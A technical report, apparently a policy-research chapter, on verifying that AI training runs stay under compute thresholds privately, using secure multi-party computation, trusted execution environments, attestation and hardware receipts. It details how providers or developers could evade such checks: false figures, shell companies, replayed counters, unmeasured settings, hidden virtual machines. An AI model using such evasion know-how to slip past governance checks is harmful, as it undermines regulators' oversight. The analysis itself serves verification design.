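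Take 10^23 FLOP as the unit. The tenant's use is then 40, 35 and 40 units, and the European threshold is 100. The providers agree to count modulo 1,009, a prime larger than any total they expect. Provider A draws two random numbers, sends 612 to B and 845 to C, and keeps whatever makes the three pieces add up to 40:

40 − 612 − 845 = −1,417 ≡ 601 (mod 1,009)

B and C do the same with their figures. Each row of this table adds up to one provider's figure, and each column shows what one provider ends up holding.

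| | Held by A | Held by B | Held by C | Row total (mod 1,009) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's figure | 601 | 612 | 845 | 40 |
| B's figure | 290 | 677 | 77 | 35 |
| C's figure | 908 | 151 | 999 | 40 |
| Column total (mod 1,009) | 790 | 431 | 912 | 115 |

Each provider adds up its own column and announces the total. The three totals, 790, 431 and 912, add up to 2,133, which is 115 modulo 1,009, so the tenant has used 115 units.

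B has seen only the number 612 from A. A drew it at random, so it is equally likely whether A's figure is 40 or 4. Even if B and C combine what they have, they hold only two of the three pieces, and the missing piece could bring the total to anything. *TL++* (2026) explains, for a different use, that additive sharing suits this kind of arithmetic because the parties can add their shares without reconstructing the original numbers.

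If the providers publish the total, however, B and C can pool their figures, subtract their combined 75 units from 115, and find A's 40. No protocol that publishes the total can prevent this. The verifier only needs to know whether the total exceeds 100, so the providers can keep the total hidden too.

### Revealing only "above" or "below"

In a secure comparison, the parties hold a number in shares and learn only whether it exceeds a limit. One method reduces this to checking a single binary digit. The providers don't announce their column totals, and one of them adds 155 to its own, so the hidden total becomes 115 + 155 = 270. Adding 155 brings a tenant's total to 256 or higher only if it was at least 101 units. For totals up to 255 units, the binary digit worth 256 is therefore 1 if the tenant exceeded the 100-unit limit and 0 if not.

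To read that digit without seeing the rest, the providers use a random mask that they prepared together and that none of them knows. They hold both the mask and its binary digits in shares. Suppose the mask is 500. They add it to the hidden number and reveal the result, 770, which tells them nothing because the mask could have been any number. They then subtract the mask again, one binary digit at a time, with its digits still in shares, and reveal only the digit worth 256. Here it is 1, so the tenant is above the threshold. (A full protocol also has to handle sums that pass 1,009 and start again from zero.)

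Subtraction in binary involves borrowing, and working out when to borrow requires the providers to multiply hidden digits. They cannot do this separately, because the product of two shared numbers includes terms such as A's piece of one times B's piece of the other. The standard solution uses two random numbers a and b, prepared in advance, and their product c, all held in shares. To multiply x by y, the providers reveal d = x − a and e = y − b, which look random, and then compute

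xy = c + db + ea + de

Each provider can compute its share of the right-hand side by itself, and one of them adds the public term de. Multiplication therefore requires one exchange of short messages, while addition requires none.

The providers could also send their shares to two or three independent servers, which would do the computation. The figures would stay private unless all the servers pooled their shares, though some faster three-server protocols require a majority of the servers to be honest. A regulator, an industry association and an outside auditor might be suitable operators, since they have little reason to collude.

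Providers could instead avoid most of the cryptography by combining their data inside a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that isolates code and data from the machine's operator. Birgersson, Artho and Balliu (2024), in *Sharing without Showing*, combined encrypted data from several owners this way. Sums and similar functions took on average 1.6 times as long as they did without protection. With this method, the parties have to trust the processor and its manufacturer instead of trusting the servers not to collude.

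### Prio, STAR and the Distributed Aggregation Protocol

Software companies already use related methods to collect statistics about their users. In Prio, which Henry Corrigan-Gibbs and Dan Boneh published in 2017, each user's device splits its answer into shares and sends them to a few servers, which add them up much as the providers did above. The device also sends a short proof that its hidden answer is valid, for example that it is 0 or 1, so that one user can't add a million to the total. Users' answers stay private if at least one server is honest, but the total is only guaranteed to be correct if all the servers follow the protocol. In a test with 434 yes-or-no questions, Prio's servers were about six times slower than a system with no privacy protection.

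The validity proof would help a verifier of compute by stopping providers from understating a customer's total. Without it, a provider could enter 989, which acts as −20 in arithmetic modulo 1009, and bring its customer's total down to 55. The proof would prevent this by showing that every figure lies between 0 and 255.

STAR, which Davidson and colleagues published in 2022, instead reveals the values that at least k users reported. Each device encrypts its value with a key derived from that value and attaches one share of the key. Once k devices have sent the same value, the collecting server has enough shares to recover the key and decrypt the value. Values sent by fewer devices stay encrypted as long as the collecting server does not collude with a second server that helps devices derive their keys. Davidson and colleagues found STAR 24 times cheaper to run than the best earlier system.

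STAR can't add up a tenant's use at different providers, such as 40, 35 and 40. If providers reported their tenants' identifiers and k were set to 3, it could show a verifier which tenants rent from at least three providers, but this would also expose every company that does so for ordinary reasons.

The Distributed Aggregation Protocol is an attempt to standardise systems like Prio, so that one organisation's devices can work with another's servers. Engineers from Cloudflare, Mozilla and Divvi Up, a privacy-preserving statistics service, began work on it in 2021, and a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many internet standards, adopted it in 2022 (Divvi Up, *The Distributed Aggregation Protocol*). It was still a draft at its nineteenth revision, in July 2026 (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement*).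 Two servers each receive one share of every report and add up their shares, and a collector combines the two sums. Privacy requires at least one server to be honest. The resources needed depend mainly on the aggregation method the servers run, which for sums is usually a descendant of Prio.

These systems assume many users, but a tenant has only a few providers. A simple sum under the Distributed Aggregation Protocol would also give the collector the full total of 115 units. Compute providers could probably reuse the software for sending and checking shares, but they would have to add the threshold comparison.

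Firms have also used secure computation for small groups and commercial secrets. In January 2008, about 1,200 Danish farmers traded contracts to grow sugar beet through an auction that kept their bids secret, even from the sugar company. The calculation took about half an hour. *Unlocking Cross-Organizational Insights* (Romanini, 2025) describes tools that let programmers with no training in cryptography write such calculations in a language similar to Python.

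### False figures

Secure computation gives the right answer for whatever numbers the parties enter. If A enters 24 instead of 40, the total comes to 99 and the answer is "below". The range proof doesn't help, because 24 is a plausible figure. A has a reason to lie if it wants to keep a valuable customer, and the lie is harder to notice than in an open report because the inputs are secret.

The providers can at least ensure that the lie leaves evidence. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (2024) describes a way to audit machine learning on private data, in which each data owner commits to its data and the computing parties check that the hidden input matches the commitment. A compute provider could similarly commit to each tenant's total on the day it sends the invoice. An auditor could later require the provider to open the commitment, then compare the figure with the invoice and the tenant's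 payment. To hide 16 units, A would then have to falsify its accounts too.

Meter readings signed by the chips would be harder to falsify, but each chip's signature covers only its own work, so A could still leave some chips out. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that most of their methods also rely on documents the exporter or chip owner could falsify, but they consider the checks worthwhile because each one makes cheating more expensive.

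### One customer under several names

The providers can add up the tenant's figures only if they know they are serving the same tenant. The tenant may have rented from provider A under its own name, from B through a subsidiary and from C through a shell company.

Private set intersection allows two organisations to find the entries that appear on both their lists without showing each other the rest. Suppose A and B both have a customer with the same registration number. Each turns the number into the same large value h by hashing it. A raises h to a secret power a, B raises it to a secret power b, and they exchange the results. Each then applies its own power to what it received. Both arrive at the same number, because

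(h^a)^b = (h^b)^a

With h = 2, a = 3 and b = 5, for example, both get 2^15 = 32,768. In practice, they use very large numbers modulo a prime, so that neither can work back to entries that don't match. Plain hashes would be unsafe because A could find B's entries by trying every AI company, the same weakness as in a commitment without a random number.

The basic method reveals to A and B which customers they share, and that may itself be a commercial secret. Other versions keep the matches hidden and feed them directly into a sum. Advertising companies have a similar problem when they want to count how many people saw an advertisement and then bought the product. ISACA's *Unlocking data collaboration use cases of secure multiparty computation in advertising technology* describes this kind of joint analysis.

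To add up a customer's use across compute providers, a regulator could give every large customer a registered number. Each provider could then enter a figure for every number on the list, with a zero for companies that aren't its customers. The entries wouldn't reveal who rented from whom.

Neither method can match a shell company to its owner, which still depends on the ownership checks in a know-your-customer scheme. Avellar and Grunewald warn that commercial screening software for these checks can miss a carefully hidden owner if its data are incomplete or out of date. Heim and colleagues add that AI is making documents easier to forge, and that they had already seen websites that claimed to generate convincing photographs of fake identity cards. A tenant that gets three identities past these checks will have three separate totals, however good the cryptography is.

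### Collusion and repeated questions

Even an answer of "above" reveals a little. B and C could work out that A contributed at least 26 units, but only by sharing their own customer data to learn that they contributed 75 between them. A law could forbid that sharing.

A dishonest participant could also interfere with the calculation. In the simple sum, C could announce a column total of 812 instead of 912 and reduce the tenant's total to 15. Stronger protocols attach a secret check value to each share, so any change will almost certainly make the calculation fail visibly instead of producing a wrong answer. These protocols require more computing and more messages.

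Repeated questions are a more serious risk to privacy. A verifier that can choose the limit can ask whether the total is at least 128 units, then 64 or 192, and so on. If the total is a whole number from 0 to 255, eight such questions are enough to find it. The verifier could also ask about all three providers and then about only two of them, and learn something about the third from the difference.

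The obvious remedy is to fix the limit, the participants and the dates in advance, and to have every server reject any other query. *Task Binding and In-Band Provisioning for DAP* (Wang and Patton, 2024) proposes an extension to the Distributed Aggregation Protocol that does something similar. The servers include a report only if all parties agree on the terms of the task.

The usual alternative is to add random noise to the total, so that no single answer is reliable. This is poorly suited to enforcing a legal limit. If the noise typically shifts the total by about 10 units (a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10), a tenant with 105 units would get the answer "below" about 31 percent of the time. Even the tenant with 115 would get that answer about 7 percent of the time. A regulator could hardly fine a company based on such an answer, so strict limits on questions seem the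 better choice.

### Why cost is not the obstacle

Providers can use secure multi-party computation to add a few numbers for each customer and compare the total with a limit. This probably takes a few hundred operations, so the overhead should be manageable, even though *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) put it at "multiple orders of magnitude". The providers don't need to repeat the training, which would be impractical with this method because even a tenfold increase in the 10^25 operations of a frontier training run would be far too expensive.

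If each of 300 operations were a million times slower than an ordinary one, the whole check would take as long as 3 × 10^8 ordinary operations, well under a second on a laptop. Delays in passing messages between the providers would add perhaps a few seconds. Ten providers with 1,000 registered customers would enter 10,000 figures, about 80 kilobytes of data before they split the figures into shares. The providers could run the check every month, and it would cost them far less than the staff who verify customers' identities.

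Getting the providers to take part is much harder. Seferis and Fist consider the main difficulty political, because the United States, the European Union and China would have to agree on a standard procedure and a body to run it. Heim and colleagues suggest following the model of the Financial Action Task Force, through which governments coordinate their rules against money laundering, but they note that some countries may prefer to attract business with looser rules. If provider C is in such a country and stays out of the scheme, the other two will add only 40 and 35, and the answer will be "below".

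## Trusted execution environments and what an attestation proves

A provider can put a false figure into any of these joint calculations because the figure comes from its own records. A figure would be harder to fake if it came from software that the provider couldn't alter, running on a chip that signed the result. Many processors on the market can already do part of this. They protect the software in a trusted execution environment (TEE) and produce a signed attestation of what has been loaded. Interest in TEEs grew with cloud computing, because customers wanted to run private work on machines that someone else controlled. A verifier doesn't control the provider's machine either, and wants to know what it is running without seeing the private work.

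### From protected memory to a signed report

Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, divides a TEE into five hardware features. The first is memory isolation, in which the processor blocks even the hypervisor from accessing a protected region of memory. On an ordinary cloud server, the hypervisor is the program that divides one physical machine into separate virtual machines, and it can normally read the memory of all of them.

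Memory encryption protects data that leave the processor. Most of a computer's memory is on separate chips, so the processor encrypts whatever it writes there with a key that no software can read. The hypervisor still manages the memory but can read only encrypted data. However, it can track which parts of the memory a program uses and when, which can reveal something about the work.

The third feature is measurement, which here means hashing each piece of software before it runs. A computer starts in stages: a small permanent program loads the firmware, which loads a bootloader, which loads the core of the operating system, which starts the applications. At each stage, the machine hashes the next piece of software and combines the result with the value in a special register:

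new value = H( old value, hash of the next stage )

Software can add to this register but can't set it to a value of its choice. If someone replaces the bootloader, the final value changes, even if every later stage is genuine. A verifier who has the approved software can calculate the correct final value in advance.

The fourth feature is a unique secret key that the manufacturer builds into each chip. The chip uses it to authenticate a second key, the attestation key, which signs the reports. The manufacturer supplies certificates, which are signed statements that a public key belongs to a particular chip or office. These form a chain from the attestation key up to the manufacturer's root key, which is the only key the verifier needs to know in advance. Without this chain, the verifier could tell that some key had signed the report, but not that the key was in a genuine chip.

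The last feature is the attestation report, which contains the measurements, the hardware and firmware versions, and a small field that the software inside the TEE can fill with its own data.

### Enclaves and confidential virtual machines

Intel's older technology, SGX, protects a single application in a region of memory called an enclave. Early enclaves were small, and programmers had to write software specially for them. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX instead protect a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. Existing software can run in one of these confidential virtual machines without being divided into protected and unprotected parts, as *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) explains.

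With this convenience, the verifier has more to check. An enclave may contain only the metering program, but a confidential virtual machine also contains an operating system, and a flaw in it could let someone tamper with the meter. *EnclaveX* (2026), a system for running AI inside TEEs, isolates individual components for this reason.

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how a TDX machine signs a report. The virtual machine asks for a report on itself, and the processor produces one with an authentication code that can be checked only on the same physical machine. A special enclave running on SGX, the older technology, checks the code and then signs the report with a key that Intel has certified, so TDX still depends on SGX. A verifier anywhere can check the signed report, which is called a quote.

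### Joining the GPU's report to the processor's

AI training takes place mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs), which have their own memory and firmware. A report on the main processor doesn't cover a GPU's firmware. Nvidia added a confidential mode to its H100 GPU, and Gu, Valdez and colleagues worked out in detail how it operates (*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, 2025). The GPU can use this mode only with a confidential virtual machine on the main processor. The two set up keys to encrypt the data that pass between them.

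Each H100 has an identity key that Nvidia fuses into the chip during manufacture. When the GPU starts, it combines this secret with measurements of its firmware to create an attestation key. The verifier checks a chain of five certificates from the attestation key to Nvidia's root. It uses its own copy of the root certificate, since a compromised machine could supply a false one. It also checks with an Nvidia service whether any certificate has been revoked.

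The verifier then checks the GPU's report, which has 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. Nvidia publishes signed lists of acceptable values, and the verifier rejects the GPU if a hash doesn't match them.

The verifier also has to know that the two reports describe the same machine, because an operator could pair a valid processor report with one from a GPU in another machine. Chantasantitam and colleagues link the reports by putting the GPU's evidence into the free field of the processor's report, so the processor's signature covers both. *C8s* (2026), a design for whole clusters of confidential machines, also combines the two reports, with the processor as the starting point for trust. Nvidia's newer Blackwell systems also encrypt the links between GPUs, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell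 GPUs* (2026).

Much of Nvidia's firmware remains secret. Gu and colleagues had to infer what some parts did by intercepting the messages between them. A correct hash shows that the GPU loaded firmware Nvidia approves of, but outsiders can't read that firmware to look for mistakes. The researchers also found that the GPU encrypts the contents of its control commands but leaves much of the accompanying information readable. A hostile host could use this to reorder, repeat or omit commands. Gu and colleagues reported their findings to Nvidia.

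### Counting a training run in private

O'Gara and colleagues outline how a chip could report how much computing it has done. Meters on the chip would track clock cycles or other signs of activity, software in a TEE would read them, and the readings would be signed with a key unique to the device. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says a TEE might prove, among other things, that total training compute stayed below a threshold, but that the method needs more research before regulators could rely on it for AI chips.

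Suppose a developer claims that a run will stay below 10^25 FLOP. The developer and the verifier agree on a software image that contains a small operating system, a metering program and a sandbox, which is a closed-off area where other code can run without altering the rest of the software. The verifier calculates the image's correct measurement. The developer's training code is secret, so the developer leaves it out of the image and loads it into the sandbox later.

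The developer starts the image in a confidential virtual machine on each server, and the verifier sends a fresh random number. The metering program generates a key pair and collects the reports from the server's GPUs. It hashes the random number, the GPU reports and its public key together, puts the hash in the free field of the processor's report, and has the processor sign the report.

The random number prevents the developer from sending an old report from a machine that has since changed. The public key prevents the developer from forwarding a genuine report from an honest server while sending FLOP figures from a different server. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* makes the general point that a report describes an environment, and a separate step has to tie that environment to whoever is at the other end of the connection.

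The verifier checks the certificates, the random number, the firmware versions and the measurement. If everything matches, training begins. When training ends, one metering program collects the others' counts over encrypted connections, adds them to its own and signs the total. It could instead compare the total with 10^25 and sign only "below" or "above".

| Step | What the verifier learns | What stays hidden |
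|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on the image | The metering program and operating system | The training code, data and model |
| Sending the random number | Nothing | Everything about the run |
| Checking the reports | The types of chip, their firmware, and that the agreed image was loaded | The training code, data and model |
| Training | Nothing, unless it asks for further reports | The progress of the run |
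| Receiving a signed total | The total FLOP | The number of parameters and tokens, though the total allows a rough guess |
| Receiving a yes-or-no answer instead | Which side of 10^25 the total is on | The total as well |

Attestation reports can reveal more than the parties intend. Each chip has its own certificate, so a verifier that sees them all can count the developer's GPUs. The metering program could avoid this by checking the GPU certificates itself and passing on only the result.

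A 69-day run will probably involve restarts, so the metering program has to save its count to disk. The developer could then restart a machine on day 30 with the file from day 10 and remove 20 days from the total. As a defence, the hardware can store a counter that can only go up, and the program can reject any saved file with a lower number. O'Gara and colleagues include such counters among the components that these systems may need.

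Chantasantitam and colleagues have built a working system with many of the same parts, on an Intel TDX processor and an H100. It signs statements about how a model was made, for example that a developer fine-tuned (further trained) one model on a certain dataset to make another. The verifier sees hashes instead of the model and data. The overhead for common operations was below 11 percent.

They had to solve a problem with large datasets, which don't fit into protected memory. The software reads records from an ordinary disk in random order, and the operator could change a record at any time. If the system hashed the records one after another, the result would depend on the order. It therefore hashes each record as training uses it and combines the hashes in a way that ignores order, much as a sum does:

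H(a) + H(b) + H(c) = H(c) + H(a) + H(b)

Real versions need a more careful combination method, but the principle is the same. Software that already handles every record could also count the tokens and calculate 6ND inside the TEE. This would give the verifier a second total to compare with the GPU's meters, still without revealing N or D.

Developers could also train outside the TEE and use it only for spot checks, as in *Trusting What You Cannot See*. The cloud company fine-tunes the model at full speed on ordinary hardware, and the customer later picks which blocks of the run a TEE recomputes. No block has to contain the whole model, so the TEE's small protected memory matters less. The customer is highly likely to catch a large deviation but could miss a change confined to a few blocks.

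### What a valid report leaves open

According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), a successful attestation check shows that a machine started with the approved software in a genuine TEE. Even that depends on the quality of the TEE, an up-to-date list of approved software, and the manufacturer. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, notes that TEEs defend mainly against software attacks, so a verifier must separately consider who has physical access to the chip.

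The approved software may contain errors. Suppose the metering program counts 16-bit arithmetic, but a bug makes it miss 8-bit arithmetic. A developer could train mostly with 8-bit numbers and receive a correctly signed total that is far too low. Every hash would still match, because the faulty program is the one the parties agreed to use.

The remedy begins with people reading the source code. Gloria Z recommends a minimal image, without remote login or tools for installing more software, which leaves less to read and fewer ways to change the machine later. But the processor runs a compiled file, so the verifier also has to know that this file came from the source code. With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical file, and therefore an identical hash. This requires everyone to use the same compiler and libraries, and many build processes add small differences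 of their own. A common alternative is to have an outside build service sign a statement that it made the file from the source, but then the verifier has to trust that service too.

A public log makes it harder for a developer to use a special version of the software for one occasion. The developer adds the hash of each release to a list that anyone can read, usually built with a Merkle tree so that edits can be detected. The verifier accepts only software on the list. A developer could still publish a dishonest version, but other people would have a chance to find it. The verifier also has to reject old releases once someone discovers a flaw in them, or the developer could go back to a version it knows how to break.

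Even good software can behave badly if the operator controls a setting that nobody measured. For example, if the metering program reads the number of GPUs from a configuration file outside the measured image, the operator can change "8" to "4". The program then ignores half the GPUs, but the attestation is still valid. Gloria Z reports that the security company Trail of Bits emphasised this kind of weakness when it audited WhatsApp's private AI service. Feature switches, environment variables (settings that a program receives from the system around it) and start-up options can all matter, and an attacker needs to find only one that the designers forgot to break the system.

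Tinfoil, a company that hosts AI models in confidential virtual machines, puts the hash of its configuration file into a start-up command that the processor measures. A small program runs first, enforces the file's settings, fetches the GPU reports and adds the results to the signed evidence. This covers the settings at start-up, but someone who later takes control of the operating system could still replace a program that the processor had measured correctly.

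The most serious gap for compute thresholds is that each report covers only one virtual machine. As Gloria Z points out, the hypervisor can start a second virtual machine on the same hardware without the metering program. The first can't detect the second, because TEEs are designed to isolate virtual machines from each other. An operator may also be able to move a GPU from the first machine to the second. The metering program could record that the GPU was removed, but not what it computed elsewhere.

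Suppose a data centre has 10,000 GPUs with a speed of 10^15 FLOP per second each, and its operator hides 10 percent of their work:

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.1 = 10^18 FLOP per second

The hidden machines would reach the European threshold in about 116 days while every declared machine produced valid reports. The verifier would have to find the hidden machines' work through compute accounting, since better metering software would not help on machines that don't run it.

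### Attestable Audits

The most complete published example of a private check by attestation concerns safety tests rather than FLOP totals. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) wanted an auditor to be able to test a model without seeing its weights and without revealing anything about the test questions to the developer.

The protocol has three stages. In the first, which is optional, a TEE converts the model to a smaller version and signs a statement linking the two versions' hashes. In the second, a fresh TEE creates an encryption key and attests to it. The developer encrypts the model for that TEE, and the auditor does the same with its test code and questions. The test code runs in a sandbox and produces a single overall score. The TEE signs this score together with the hashes of the model and test, and publishes the result in a log.

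In the third stage, the developer offers the model to users inside another TEE. This TEE compares the model's hash with the one in the log and stops if they differ. A user gets a signed record linking the question, the answer, the model and its audit score. The developer therefore can't have a cautious model audited and then secretly serve a different one to these users.

Schnabl and colleagues tested the protocol with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model about one-fiftieth the size of Llama 3.1 405B. They used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which run on CPUs without a GPU, and had to compress the weights to 4-bit numbers to fit the model into memory. They ran 500 prompts from each of three tests, covering general knowledge, summarisation and toxic output.

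| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Score on the knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor with an enclave | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| Same number of processor cores, no enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| Nvidia L40S GPU, no enclave, 16-bit weights | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

The enclave reduced the speed by only about 10 percent but more than doubled the cost, because the researchers had to rent a larger machine, half of whose cores were outside the enclave. Running without a GPU added much more to the cost. Based on the prices Schnabl and colleagues give, the enclave is about 48 times as expensive as a GPU. The ratio of 21.7 that they report for their system is for the processor without an enclave. At the measured speed, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours in the enclave and eight minutes on the GPU. They expect that a version on GPUs with a confidential mode could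 reduce the extra cost to about five times, but they did not build one.

The experiment therefore shows that the protocol works on a small model, while its cost figures mostly reflect the choice of hardware. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) includes this work among methods that need much less computing than zero-knowledge proofs. However, the verifier must trust a manufacturer. In this case, Amazon supplies both the cloud service and the hardware that attests to it, so a verifier that distrusts Amazon gains little.

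Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several manufacturers, so that each party can rely on the one it trusts. This makes it harder to get a false result accepted, but it also makes a leak more likely, because the model and questions are then in several TEEs and a flaw in any one could expose them.

### Private AI services already on sale

Apple, Google, WhatsApp and Tinfoil use similar methods to offer AI services where, they say, even their own staff can't spy on users' conversations. The user's app requests an attestation, checks it, and only then sends an encrypted question. Gloria Z argues that these companies have a commercial reason to solve many of the problems a verifier faces, such as how to publish software for inspection and how to include GPUs in the protected area. An auditor could make largely the same check as the app, without reading any user's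 conversation.

These services are good evidence that ordinary companies can run attestation on a large scale and keep it working through software updates. But *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI in use, notes that Google's and Amazon's main AI products, Vertex AI and Bedrock, don't give customers access to models inside a TEE through their standard interfaces, although both companies sell confidential computing for other purposes.

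The services also answer questions with finished models rather than train new ones. One conversation may need only a few GPUs for a few seconds, while a frontier training run needs thousands working together for months and has its own costs and technical limits. Apple and WhatsApp want their users to be able to confirm their honesty, but a developer hoping to hide a training run would look for mistakes in the same software and keep quiet about them.

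### Workload receipts

A more ambitious proposal would give every intermediate result a record of the computing used to produce it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI chip sealed in a tamper-proof case with a second, smaller processor, called a guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the chip would pass through the guarantee processor, so it could record work in every virtual machine on that chip, which a metering program inside one virtual machine can't do.

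The guarantee processors would issue signed "receipts". Suppose chips A, B and C contribute 3 × 10^24, 4 × 10^24 and 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to a model. Each produces a receipt for its share, and another guarantee processor combines them into a receipt for 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP. It can then issue a final receipt that states only that the model took less than 10^25 FLOP. The verifier sees the final receipt, and the developer keeps the detailed ones.

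During training, chips constantly pass partial results to one another. Each result would carry its receipt, so that a guarantee processor could trace the finished model back to the random numbers from which training started. Simply adding up the work listed on the receipts would count some of it twice. Suppose a result that took 4 units of work goes to two chips, and each adds 1 unit. Their receipts show 5 units each, so when the chips combine their results, adding the receipts gives 10 units, although the real total is 6. The receipts therefore have to identify where each part of the total came from.

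This scheme would need new hardware. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that a small, dedicated processor would be easier to inspect than a whole AI chip and that its maker could publish the design without giving away trade secrets. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect early ones to need occasional physical inspections. Inspectors would then have to know who owned the chips and where they were, which would reduce privacy.

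Receipts also depend on what counts as an input. A developer could half-train a model on undeclared chips, then load the weights onto declared ones in a file labelled as training data. The receipts would cover only the second half of the training. Petrie and colleagues think this problem can probably be solved. Requiring a receipt for every input would not solve it, because ordinary web text doesn't have one.

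## What secure hardware costs on large GPU clusters

Petrie and colleagues' guarantee processor would need new hardware, but many data centres already have Nvidia GPUs with a confidential mode. A regulator could in principle require developers to use this mode for every large training run. Whether developers would accept this depends largely on how much it slows training. In published tests on servers with eight GPUs, confidential mode made each training step take 11 to 48 percent longer. No published measurement appears to cover a larger cluster, although a frontier run needs thousands of such servers.

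### Where the time goes

A GPU in confidential mode computes at almost its normal speed. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports that Nvidia's B300 GPU multiplied large matrices, which is most of the computation in training a language model, at 99.8 percent of its usual speed. Nvidia protects the GPU's own memory, which is in the same package as the processor cores, by blocking outside access instead of encrypting the memory. The delays arise when data leave the package.

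A GPU normally reads data straight from the main processor's memory. In confidential mode, the processor has to encrypt the data and copy them to a shared staging area, where the GPU collects them. Yin and Wang found that this cut the transfer speed from 55 to 11 gigabytes per second. The text for one training step is small, so the lower speed often matters little. But the processor also has to encrypt its commands to the GPU, and a training step can involve thousands of them. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* reports a time of 15.7 microseconds per command, up from 3.5.

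GPUs in the same server exchange data over NVLink, Nvidia's own high-speed connection, which Blackwell GPUs such as the B200 and B300 encrypt in confidential mode. On four B200s, the most common type of exchange in training slowed from 185 to 156 gigabytes per second, a drop of 16 percent. (The paper's own table gives 10 percent, which doesn't match its figures.)

*How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) found that confidential mode also adds 10 to 15 microseconds to each exchange between GPUs, even when the message is tiny. The delay was nearly the same on the older Hopper generation, which doesn't encrypt NVLink, so Verma and Drean conclude that it comes from the GPU's firmware setting up each exchange. The switch that connects Blackwell GPUs can normally add up their results as these pass through, but confidential mode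 treats the switch as untrusted, so the GPUs have to do the adding themselves.

A network card can normally read a GPU's memory directly when sending data to another server. Confidential mode blocked this on the B200 system, so the data would have to pass through a CPU and an encrypted staging area at each end.

### Calculation and communication in one training step

The simplest way to train on several GPUs is to give each one a copy of the model and different examples. The GPUs then exchange their proposed changes to the parameters and average them. The size of this exchange depends on the number of parameters, while the amount of calculation also grows with the number of examples, called the batch size. With a larger batch, the GPUs therefore do more arithmetic for each byte they exchange.

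Suppose a step consists of 2 seconds of calculation and 2 seconds of exchange. Confidential mode slows the exchange by the ratio measured on the B200s, and the GPUs have to wait an extra 12 microseconds for each of 10,000 commands:

exchange: 2 × 185/156 ≈ 2.37 seconds

extra wait for commands: 10,000 × 12 microseconds = 0.12 seconds

whole step: 2 + 2.37 + 0.12 = 4.49 seconds

Confidential mode adds 0.49 seconds to the original 4-second step, an increase of 12 percent. With a batch four times as large, the calculation takes 8 seconds and the whole step takes 10. Confidential mode still adds only 0.49 seconds, or 5 percent, if the number of commands stays the same and each command does more work. But developers can't keep enlarging the batch to save time, because beyond some size the extra examples improve the model less.

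Developers usually hide part of the exchange by sending the changes in small pieces while the GPUs are still calculating. In confidential mode, each piece adds a delay. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, worked out how many times a GPU has to encrypt or decrypt something in one step. If n GPUs pass their results around a ring, and they do this k times per step, the number for each GPU is

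4 × k × (n − 1)

GPT-2 XL, an older language model, needed 142 such exchanges per step, so each of four GPUs would encrypt or decrypt 1,704 times. Lee and colleagues measured a 41.6-fold slowdown with a batch size of one, which fell to about threefold when they combined the changes into pieces about ten times as large. But they had to imitate Nvidia's multi-GPU mode with their own encryption code, because Nvidia hadn't released the necessary drivers. Tests on real hardware have since found far smaller slowdowns, though the advice to send fewer, larger pieces probably still holds.

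### Measured slowdowns in training

Two teams have published training tests on Nvidia's real multi-GPU modes. Verma and Drean report lost throughput, which the table converts to extra time. For example, a machine that does 18 percent less work per hour takes 22 percent longer to finish the same step.

| Model and method | GPUs | Extra time per step | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43-billion-parameter model that uses only part of itself for each token | 8 B200 | 11% | *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* |
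| 41-billion-parameter model, 16-bit numbers | 8 B200 | 13% | Same |
| Same model, 8-bit numbers | 8 B200 | 24% | Same |
| Gemma 4 31B, all parameters | 8 H200 (Hopper) | 22% | Verma and Drean |
| Gemma 4 31B, LoRA | 8 H200 (Hopper) | 48% | Same |
| Llama 3.3 70B, all parameters | 8 B300 | 27% | Same |
| Llama 3.3 70B, LoRA | 8 B300 | 42% | Same |

LoRA trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. It needs less calculation than full training but much of the same coordination, so the delays take up a larger share of each step. A frontier run trains all the parameters, so 11 to 27 percent is the more relevant range. The B200 paper summarizes the training overhead as 10 to 13 percent, but this excludes its 8-bit result, and 8-bit training is common among developers who want speed.

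Slower links can't explain all of the 27 percent loss for Llama 3.3. In Verma and Drean's tests, the links between Blackwell GPUs kept 89 percent of their bandwidth, so even a step spent entirely on transfers would take only about 12 percent longer. The rest of the loss probably comes from slower commands, the fixed delay on each exchange, and the extra additions the GPUs have to do.

These results are limited evidence for a policy decision. Neither team lists the batch sizes for its training results, and Verma and Drean ran each test only once in each mode. Both teams work for companies that sell confidential AI services, which gives them a reason to prefer low figures. It also means they know how to tune the hardware, so a first-time user might get worse results.

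### How much better software can recover

There is more evidence on inference, and the results vary widely with the software. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reports a performance loss below 7 percent for most typical requests. In newer results on Blackwell GPUs, the loss ranges from almost nothing to more than a third. "Adapted" in the table means that programmers had changed the software to suit confidential mode.

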